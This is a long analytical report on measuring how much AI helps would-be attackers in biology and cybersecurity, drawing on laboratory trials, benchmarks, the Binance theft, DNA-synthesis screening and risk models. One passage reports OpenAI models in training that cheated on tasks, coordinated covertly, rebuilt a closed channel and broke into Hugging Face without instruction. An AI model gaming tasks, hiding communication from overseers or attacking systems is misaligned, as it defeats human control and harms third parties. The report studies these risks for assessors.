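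Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in AI. Most of the assisted participants also seem to have had little trouble getting past safeguards, since 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. A direct test of the safeguards would be stronger evidence, since participants may not have mentioned every refusal.

### What does the Virology Capabilities Test show?

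One of the eight sets in that study was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the respondent must select all the true ones and no false ones. A random guess is right about 6% of the time on a list of four statements and 0.1% of the time on a list of ten.

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues' help. They scored 22%, which is much better than it sounds because the marking was so strict. Novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models. According to METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, OpenAI's o3, a now old model released in early 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

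These scores are good evidence that a model can give expert-level advice about a clearly described laboratory problem. Experts wrote the questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice with a failed experiment would have to write that description themselves, and may not know which details are relevant. The test also leaves out the manual work of carrying out the advice, and how one mistake leads to another over months of work.

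Companies used to rely on their models' low scores on biology tests to help rule out risks. METR points out that they no longer can, because models now outperform experts on most of these tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, although some hard ones still separate newer models from older ones.

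### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, run in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the developers' safety classifiers.

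Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no protocols, and had to work out which supplies they needed. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. These tasks and two smaller ones imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

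| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters, who were subject experts and people with strong prediction records, had expected models to more than double the success rate. The group with models did slightly worse, but the difference was one person, which is too small to be meaningful.

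With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a fairly large effect on this outcome. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

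Other measurements suggest the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. This difference just missed the usual standard for significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

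The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models. How much a larger effect would matter depends on the other obstacles. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

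### Why did the models help so little at the bench?

Much of the models' advice was bad, so novices' lack of hands-on skill may not fully explain why the models didn't help them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right DNA fragments from a list. That choice takes no manual skill, and a model ought to be able to help with it.

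In the model group, 12 people finished the task. The group's notebooks showed that only 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method, so the success rate at the manual stage was as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. The original analysis recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, which implied a rate of 12 in 56, or 21%, and made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones.

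Better advice might have helped a lot. Sixty people in the model group had requested materials, and if 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

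Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Some participants hardly used them, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Yet participants who used the models more, or uploaded more photographs, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Practice in asking good questions may matter more than the number of questions. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

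The trial could overstate or understate the risk of real misuse. Participants had a working laboratory and a stocked list of supplies, which a real novice would have to obtain. But they could not study at home, had only eight weeks, and used ordinary chat products without specialised tools. According to METR's post, by a co-author of the trial, nobody yet knows which way the overall error goes.

Repeating the trial with newer models would settle some of this, but it would be slow. This trial took four people working full time for more than a year, during which the companies released four new leading models. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a good set of biology questions. For models that developers can still restrict after release, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check what cheaper tests mean. Another project, with $3.4 million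 from the Hewlett Foundation, will study how closely test scores track real laboratory ability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

### Is tacit knowledge a real barrier?

Researchers were arguing about tacit knowledge and biological weapons long before language models. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks that tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making these weapons and that people repeatedly overestimate how much new technology lowers it. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* relies mainly on the history of state weapons programmes.

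In one case, a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. Production there took five years. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that if trained staff with official support couldn't work from the documents alone, a novice with AI-written instructions is unlikely to do better.

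The argument is that a novice can't tell whether a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice has to be adapted to local equipment and materials, which takes experience. Some know-how belongs to a team rather than any one person, and is lost when the team breaks up. Making an agent is also only an early stage of making a weapon, and each later stage needs different skills. A George Mason University podcast (2024) also includes Ouagrham-Gormley's point that new tools, such as AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve.

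Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, pointing to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training and to past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 and found that the models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In an earlier version of the paper, they called it a mistake to assume that biological weapons development requires tacit knowledge at all.

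Neither kind of evidence applies easily to a novice using a current model. The Soviet factory had to mass-produce a weapon, so someone with smaller aims might skip much of that work. The Norwegian case involved chemistry, and we hear less about people who tried something similar and failed. The conversations with models are evidence only of the quality of the instructions, because nobody in that part of the study had to carry them out.

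The disagreement comes down to which skills the easiest dangerous route requires. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also writing for SecureBio, believe that it requires only basic laboratory skills. They object to treating all tacit knowledge as one barrier, because people can learn some of it in days:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
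| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

This is more useful than asking whether tacit knowledge matters, and it gives an assessor something to compare with the time an actor has in a threat profile. An actor with six months could learn the first few skills but not the last. But outsiders can't easily check the claim that basic skills are enough, because describing the easiest route in detail would be dangerous.

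Active Site's trial has results that count against both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, although researchers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Hands-on skill was less of a barrier there than Ouagrham-Gormley's account suggests. In the DNA task, however, many novices followed wrong advice that an expert would probably have caught, which is the problem Ouagrham-Gormley warns about. This problem should shrink as models make fewer mistakes, even if novices get no better at spotting them.

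### Low-skill attackers online

AI should help an unskilled person more with hacking than with laboratory work. Hacking requires less physical skill, its results are easier to check, and a novice can let an AI agent type the commands.

Amazon's security team described a likely example in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical skill had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls had weak passwords and login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, so the attacker did not need to find new flaws. When the attacker met better defences, they generally moved on to an easier target.

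AI seems to have increased the number of victims this attacker could reach more than the sophistication of the attacks. Trying weak passwords is an old technique, but doing it in dozens of countries and then finding a way through each victim's network used to take a team or a lot of time. An assessor who asked only whether a novice could break into a well-defended company would have missed the harm this attacker caused.

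Cases like this one can't measure uplift because they have no control group. The same attacker might have done nearly as well with older automated tools, and investigators see only the attackers they catch, who may be the less careful ones. There is no well-known hacking trial comparable to Active Site's. The study of the university network compared AI agents with professionals, so it did not test what novices could do with those agents.

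Such a trial would be easier to run than a laboratory one. Researchers could randomly assign novices to work on a cyber range with an agent, with a chatbot or with the internet alone. Novices with a chatbot would have to understand enough to run the commands and report the results, while those with an agent would mostly have to set a goal. Comparing these two groups would show how much the tool harness reduces the skill still required.

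### What do experts gain?

Experts already have most of what a model offers a novice. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), specialists in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in a neighbouring field may gain more because a model can fill in the parts of the other discipline that they never learned. A chemist who turns to biology, for instance, already knows how to work in a laboratory and can judge at least some of the model's advice.

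Experts can also do more with the same model because they are better at noticing mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI has sped up trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in their own study. CSIS describes a project from August 2026 in which researchers used specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff and extensive laboratory work, so it is a better guide to what AI could add to a capable laboratory than to what a novice could do with it.

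There is much less trial evidence on experts than on novices. Even the Virology Capabilities Test results leave a gap:

| Average score | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 28% |
| Experts | 22% | Not tested |

The missing score for experts with models would show how much the user's expertise still matters. If it were also about 28%, expertise would add almost nothing on this test once people had a model. If it were 60%, models would have widened the gap between novices and experts from 17 points to 32.

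A laboratory trial with experts would be even harder to run. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that dangerous research needs closer supervision. It recommends starting pilot studies now. Meanwhile, developers are making decisions without this evidence. James Zhang, who proposed the taxonomy of threat actors, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

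A small relative gain for experts may matter more than a large one for novices. Doubling a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds 0.01 percentage points. Raising an expert's chance from 20% to 25% adds 5 points, 500 times as much per person who tries. But there are far more novices than experts, so an assessment needs estimates of the absolute gain for both groups. A trial that reports only relative improvement doesn't provide them.

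### Can agents make the operator's skill irrelevant?

Some cyberattacks already require almost no hacking skill from the operator. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had told them to attack it. According to CSIS, models in training had begun cheating weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks, and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days and later used it during the break-in. The people running the system supplied the models, the computing power and the setting, but contributed no hacking skill to the attack.

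The models that broke into the Zero Energy range also worked without human help. Someone with such a model, if it had no working safeguards, would mainly need to describe a goal. They would still have to do some things themselves, such as choosing a victim worth attacking, turning stolen data into money and avoiding arrest. A criminal may be good at these without knowing anything about computers. Getting a suitable model also takes some skill, since a novice may not know how to remove refusals or get past an identity check.

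Agents also change which skills are useful. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven models on choosing and running specialised biological software, which normally takes an expert. The agents could do many of the first steps, though not reliably. The researchers then gave them instructions with increasing biological detail, to imitate operators who knew more. The extra detail helped with some tasks but not others, and on one task many of the models did worse with it.

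Lee and colleagues think the additional information was the wrong kind for that task, because the agents were failing at things like handling data. An operator with deep biological knowledge might therefore not know what to tell an agent, and one who understood software could have been more useful. This is only one study of early steps with two tools, but it is a reason not to assume that experts will always get more from an agent than novices will.

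To do laboratory work, an AI agent also needs equipment it can control. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such a laboratory reduces the practical skill its users need, but that people still built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns. The demonstrations covered only work with DNA and similar molecules, and none involved living cells or animals. Someone misusing a laboratory like this could need very little bench skill, but would first have to get access to one.

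## When do laboratories, materials and access to targets decide the outcome?

For someone who wants to misuse a laboratory like AutoDNA, access may be the bottleneck, the one missing asset that holds the project back. If so, a better model changes little until laboratories become easier to access.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to cause a certain biological harm. Of these, 300 already know how, and 5 of the 300 have a suitable laboratory. A new model then teaches the other 700. The number of people who could go ahead depends on who can get a laboratory:

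| | Only the original 5 have a laboratory | Anyone can hire one |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 5 | 300 |
| With the model | 5 | 1,000 |

The model adds nobody in the first column and 700 people in the second. An assessor who found the model harmless in the first situation would have to repeat the assessment if a cheap laboratory service opened, even though the model was the same.

Real bottlenecks are less absolute than this, because good advice can make a scarce input go further. Someone with enough material for three attempts, each with a 10% chance of working, has about a 27% chance of at least one success. If a model helps them avoid mistakes and raises the chance per attempt to 30%, the overall chance rises to about 66% with the same material. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a similar warning from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that AI could help non-state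 groups acquire biological agents sooner by troubleshooting failed experiments. The paper also stresses that its conclusions about biological terrorism are especially uncertain.

### Is information still scarce?

Attack plans no longer seem scarce. On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. The plans included mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, according to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. If four popular chatbots already supply such plans, a fifth that does the same adds little. But we can't tell from this result how many people could carry one out.

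AI may be more useful to groups that already have the other assets. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich in interviews that the group had begun using AI years ago. Boko Haram already has fighters, weapons and targets within reach, so AI can make it more effective without supplying any of these.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the CTC at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical. Boko Haram does use AI, but its use fits this preference for easy tools. An assessor could therefore start with what a group already has and does, then ask what AI would add.

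### What does a biological project need besides a model?

Most people who work in a laboratory get access through an employer or a university, which decides who has a key and who supervises them. An assessor can estimate how many people have access to suitable laboratories and how closely they are supervised. A rough estimate is enough, since the main purpose in a threat profile is to distinguish hundreds of people from hundreds of thousands.

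*Contract laboratories* do experiments for paying clients, and *automated laboratories* let customers send instructions for machines to carry out. Either could replace a laboratory, its equipment and some hands-on skill, so they matter more than their small share of research might suggest. The provider also has a chance to notice a suspicious request. A survey of these services should find out what work each one accepts, how it checks customers, whether a biologist reviews requests, and whether providers warn each other about customers they have turned away.

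Biological design tools fall outside the draft American guidance on misuse risk, so an assessor needs another way to decide which ones deserve attention. One option is an index that scores each tool on what it can design, whether laboratory results confirm that its designs work, how much skill it requires and whether anyone can download it. A high score means the tool could help someone who can build and test its designs. Researchers have used such tools to design viruses that infect bacteria, but without a laboratory they would have had only a list of candidate genomes.

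*Ordered DNA* is the input with the most developed system of checks. Researchers routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness agency, explains the concern that people without a legitimate purpose could obtain dangerous genetic sequences this way. Screening usually works as follows:

1. The customer sends the supplier the sequence they want, as text.
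2. Software compares it with a database of *sequences of concern*, such as those that help an organism cause disease.
3. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.
4. The supplier fills or refuses the order and keeps a record.

An auditor can test a supplier by placing harmless orders that should trigger a check and counting how many do. The auditor should also count how many ordinary orders the supplier holds up by mistake, because a supplier that held up every order would get a perfect score on the first count.

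A high average detection rate across suppliers can be misleading. Suppose each of ten suppliers independently catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who tried all ten would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one order through. If the suppliers shared records of suspicious orders, the first refusal could alert the other nine and the police. An audit should therefore cover both how many dangerous orders suppliers catch and what they do after refusing one.

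### Which rules apply to DNA orders in 2026?

The US government has required screening only as a condition of research funding, and it withdrew that requirement in 2025. Its first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026), as was the 2023 revision. In April 2024, the White House science office made screening a condition of federal funding for life-sciences research. The condition covered purchases of synthetic DNA and of benchtop machines that make it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

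A laboratory with a benchtop machine can make DNA without placing an order, so no supplier can check the sequence. Under the framework, manufacturers were to build screening into the machines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The framework also encouraged suppliers to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a regulated organism or toxin. Such checks become more useful as design tools produce sequences not found in any known organism.

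In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. As of July 2026, they had not done so, according to Legis1, which cites the Congressional Research Service. American suppliers can still follow the voluntary guidance and industry standards, but a buyer who seeks a supplier that doesn't screen would not be breaking a funding condition.

Even the 2024 framework did not cover buyers without federal funding. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged the White House science office to engage Congress early, so that lawmakers would act sooner on screening outside federally funded research. According to the AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026), Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed a bipartisan bill on gene synthesis screening in January 2026. In June, scientists, security experts and former White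 House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in a letter covered in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a screening mandate would help responsible companies, which already screen voluntarily, because competitors that refused to screen would lose access to the American market, the world's largest for synthetic DNA. That seems right for companies that want American customers, but those that sell elsewhere would have less reason to screen.

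An AI developer's risk assessment can become outdated when the outside barriers it counts on change, even if the model stays the same. An assessment that relied on the funding condition in April 2025 would have needed revision the following month.

### What does a cyberattacker need besides a model?

A cyberattacker needs no laboratory, but still needs *operational infrastructure*, the machines and access from which to run an attack:

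- *Accounts* with AI services, cloud companies and other websites, preferably in someone else's name.
- *Servers* that send commands and receive stolen data.
- *Credentials*, such as passwords and access keys, that let the attacker pass as a legitimate user.
- *A foothold*, which is a first machine or account under the attacker's control inside the target's network.

Accounts and servers rarely limit attackers, who can open or rent them cheaply or steal them. Credentials and footholds are harder to get because they belong to a particular target. An assessor can measure how much they matter by running the same model on a cyber range from outside the network, with a stolen password, and from a machine inside. If the model does far better with the password, the target's control of its passwords is a real barrier to someone using that model. Booz Allen took this approach in its tests with and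 without a stolen password.

Lack of access to a target is a less dependable barrier than lack of a laboratory, because a capable model can sometimes gain access by itself. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy range even though its designers had planted no way in. An assessor should therefore test each new model both from outside the target and with a password. If the model does as well from outside, lack of a password is no longer what limits it.

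### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after five months spent getting into employees' computers. The account in Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, draws on the company's incident report and shows which asset each step provided:

| Date | What happened | What the attackers gained |
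|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool | Information about his job and his colleagues |
| September | A fake recruiter contacted a second engineer, who later downloaded a coding test containing malware | A foothold on his computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used that computer together with Binance's internal AI tool | Control of the systems that two wallet developers used |
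| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers | The money |

Binance had noticed the June infection, replaced the engineer's computer and reset his credentials. This cut off the attackers' access, but they kept what they had learned about the team. The second approach took several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the invented company's supposed chief executive. Emptying the first wallets took only four minutes. A model that wrote attack code faster would have saved little of the five months, unless it also sped up the search for a way in.

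The attackers don't appear to have stolen the private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence of a key leak and that the attacker had submitted unauthorised withdrawals through an internal service. Access to a system that could use the keys was enough to withdraw funds, so an assessor who listed only the target's secrets would have missed this asset.

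The AI tool raises the same problem because it was already inside the target, whereas misuse assessments usually assume that the attacker brings the model. Employees' AI tools often need permission to read code, run commands or change systems, and an intruder on an employee's computer may be able to use those permissions. A threat profile should include an outsider who has taken over a legitimate user's account, and the test should give the model the permissions it would have inside a real company. Account checks may not help much, because the account belongs to a genuine customer.

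The theft is good evidence that a target's AI can become an attacker's asset, but weak evidence of how much the tool helped, since the attackers might have reached the two developers' systems without it. They may also have used AI of their own. Constantin notes that security experts have warned that groups of this kind may be using it for cryptocurrency thefts. But the tracing firm Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made decisions about moving the money, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

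The thieves also needed a way to spend the money. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and urged other cryptocurrency companies to block transactions from its addresses. North Korea denied involvement. By 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, although the thieves had spread the funds over some 12,000 wallets. An assessment that ended when the money left Binance would have overstated the thieves' gain by that $2.85 billion and left out one of the more effective defences.

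### How do separate choices combine?

Several organisations usually control the assets needed for an attack, and each may expect another to stop it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could together make such an event possible. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. This one describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine predictions that a real attack could prove wrong.

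Its co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a major event is defined as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. The Binance theft exceeded the financial threshold six times over, but it was not an act of terrorism.

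Casper expects the first very large event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction rules out only well-protected closed models, but it gives assessors a reason to examine how users get access to a model as well as what the model can do.

Suppose a developer publishes a model that can help with a dangerous project, a hosting platform distributes a version that no longer refuses requests, and a government leaves sales of a necessary material unregulated. If the attack depends on all three, a better decision by any one could prevent it. But the developer may assume the material is hard to buy, while the government assumes the model will refuse. Each is then counting on a barrier that the other has not provided. An assessor can catch this by writing down who maintains each barrier and asking them whether it works.

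### Are chokepoints better places to act than the model?

A chokepoint is a place where many routes to harm depend on a few suppliers or gatekeepers, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA. Unlike controls on a model, controls there still work after someone has downloaded the weights and removed the refusals. They can also stop people who don't use AI. The Government Accountability Office's results strengthen the case for these controls, since a developer can't count on refusals to prevent people from obtaining plans.

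The main weakness is uneven coverage, since even a well-run chokepoint reduces risk only for the routes that pass through it. A rule that applies only to buyers with federal funding leaves out buyers who answer to no institution, and suppliers in different countries may follow different rules.

AI might also help people get around a lack of materials. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a model could give guidance on sourcing them as well as on designing a pathogen. It suggests that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, could have done far more damage with AI. Aum had money and its own laboratories, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed, so laboratory access was probably not what held it back. For a group like that, expert advice might supply what was missing, and controls on laboratory space would do little.

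For biology, the case for acting at chokepoints is still strong. DNA suppliers can check orders whichever model the customer used, and the checks are justified even without settling how much AI helps. In cyberattacks, the assets are easier to replace and there are far more gatekeepers, although the frozen Binance funds show that some chokepoints work even after a successful attack. In both cases, assessors still need to test the model to find out whether the chokepoint will work.

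A useful test would be to give a model a harmless laboratory project and rule out the usual suppliers. Experts could judge whether the model's alternatives would work and compare them with those people found using only a search engine. Tests of laboratory knowledge, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, don't measure this ability to find substitutes. If the model regularly found workable ones, its developer could no longer treat restricted supply as a fixed limit on what users could do.

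## How can the assets be combined into one estimate of risk?

Assessments of models, harnesses, computing power and laboratories produce test scores, dollar amounts and headcounts, which can't simply be added together. The usual way to combine them is to choose a particular attacker, list the steps that attacker must complete, and estimate the chance of success at each one. The arithmetic is simple, but the result is easy to misread, especially for someone who wants to know how much of the risk comes from the model.

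### Whose chances are these?

An estimate has to start with a threat actor, because a better harness may help a professional a great deal and do nothing for someone who can't install it. Zhang describes threat actors by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. A profile consists of a tier or a range of tiers for each attribute. Zhang's two invented examples are a radicalised microbiologist who works alone in a shared university laboratory and a group of five criminals who want money.

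| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | Microbiologist | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writing prompts to inventing new methods | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None to mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | A few people to an institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Public resources to large facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
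| Money | Under $1,000 to over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day to over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A profile can change which test an evaluator runs. The microbiologist already knows the science, so a model that provides it adds little, but one that helps with planning might add more. Zhang therefore suggests testing planning for this profile and recruiting people with doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates.

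Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars, while Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million. A $1 million budget is therefore unusual for a terrorist, and an assessor who chooses a profile with one should explain why.

Zhang's survey covers twelve company policies published by 21 April 2026, and few of them give enough detail to fill in such a table. Magic's comes closest, with a skill level, a time limit and a budget. Amazon's describes a "moderately skilled" hacker with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, Microsoft's defines an expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field, but for hacking it refers to an undefined "low-skilled actor". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe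 any threat actors. If one company assumes a novice and another assumes someone with a PhD, the same 20-point uplift means different things in their reports.

The taxonomy comes from a master's project at Tsinghua University, and its tiers need more work. Zhang describes the microbiologist as having little experience with AI beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest tier of technical skill, but places the microbiologist in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang also places the criminal group, which rents its infrastructure, in the tier for actors who own theirs. If Zhang finds the tiers hard to apply, two companies may well apply them differently. Having several assessors classify the same actors separately would be a sensible check.

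Zhang's six attributes also leave out motive, access to a target and the number of people who fit each profile. They are a good checklist for describing one actor, but an estimate of total risk needs all three missing items.

### Which stages does AI make cheaper?

Serious cyberattacks are rare partly because they take a lot of skilled work. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow or difficult. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, resembles the way statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods:

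1. Choose a basket of typical attacks. They chose seven kinds, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Split each attack into stages and find the expensive ones.
3. Test the model on tasks from those stages.
4. Estimate how much the model would reduce the cost of each attack.

To find which stages of an attack take the most resources, ten security experts at Google estimated how much time and money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each of 13 major attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues call any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources a bottleneck, so one attack can have several. On average, preparing the attack tools took 36% of the resources, researching the target took 19%, and installing software on the victim's machine took 3%.

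These shares help an assessor judge which test results matter. If AI halved the cost of preparing the tools, the whole attack would become 18% cheaper. If it made installation free, the saving would be only 3%, however well the model scored on installation tasks. Help with one stage can't save more than that stage's share of the total cost, so an attacker who got the tools for free would still pay the other 64%.

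The method also showed that most evaluations tested whether models could exploit software flaws, while few tested skills such as avoiding detection. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, succeeded on about 6% of the first kind of task and 40% of the second.

A Google expert's costs are a poor guide to a novice's, because a novice may be unable to complete a difficult stage at any price. A model that makes such a stage possible for novices could matter much more than the stage's share of an expert's costs suggests. The method also does not estimate how many more attacks would follow if attacks became, say, 18% cheaper.

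### From attackers to expected damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate the resulting damage in dollars. Their project, led by the organisation SaferAI, uses four numbers for each kind of attack:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

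Suppose that 100 criminals each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $2 million a year. Now suppose AI brings in 20% more criminals, lets each make 50% more attempts, and doubles the chance of success. The expected damage rises to $7.2 million, or 3.6 times as much, although none of the four numbers more than doubled. An assessor who accounted only for the higher chance of success would estimate $4 million.

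Murray and colleagues built nine such models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplied the chances of completing the necessary steps. They made a baseline estimate for attackers with little or no help from AI, then estimated how the numbers would change with the best AI of late 2025 and with a future AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure.

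The hard part is converting a benchmark score into a number of criminals, because no data connect the two. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and estimate how each number would change. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds.

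In seven of the nine models, the best AI of the time increased the expected damage. None of the four numbers was consistently the main reason, so AI seemed to affect both the quantity and the quality of attacks. In the espionage model the damage fell, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI would hinder highly skilled operators. Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline's, which can lower an average even if nothing else changes. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the espionage result supports that advice.

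### What evidence should each number rest on?

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, don't calculate a risk at all. They sort the evidence about a particular misuse into three stages:

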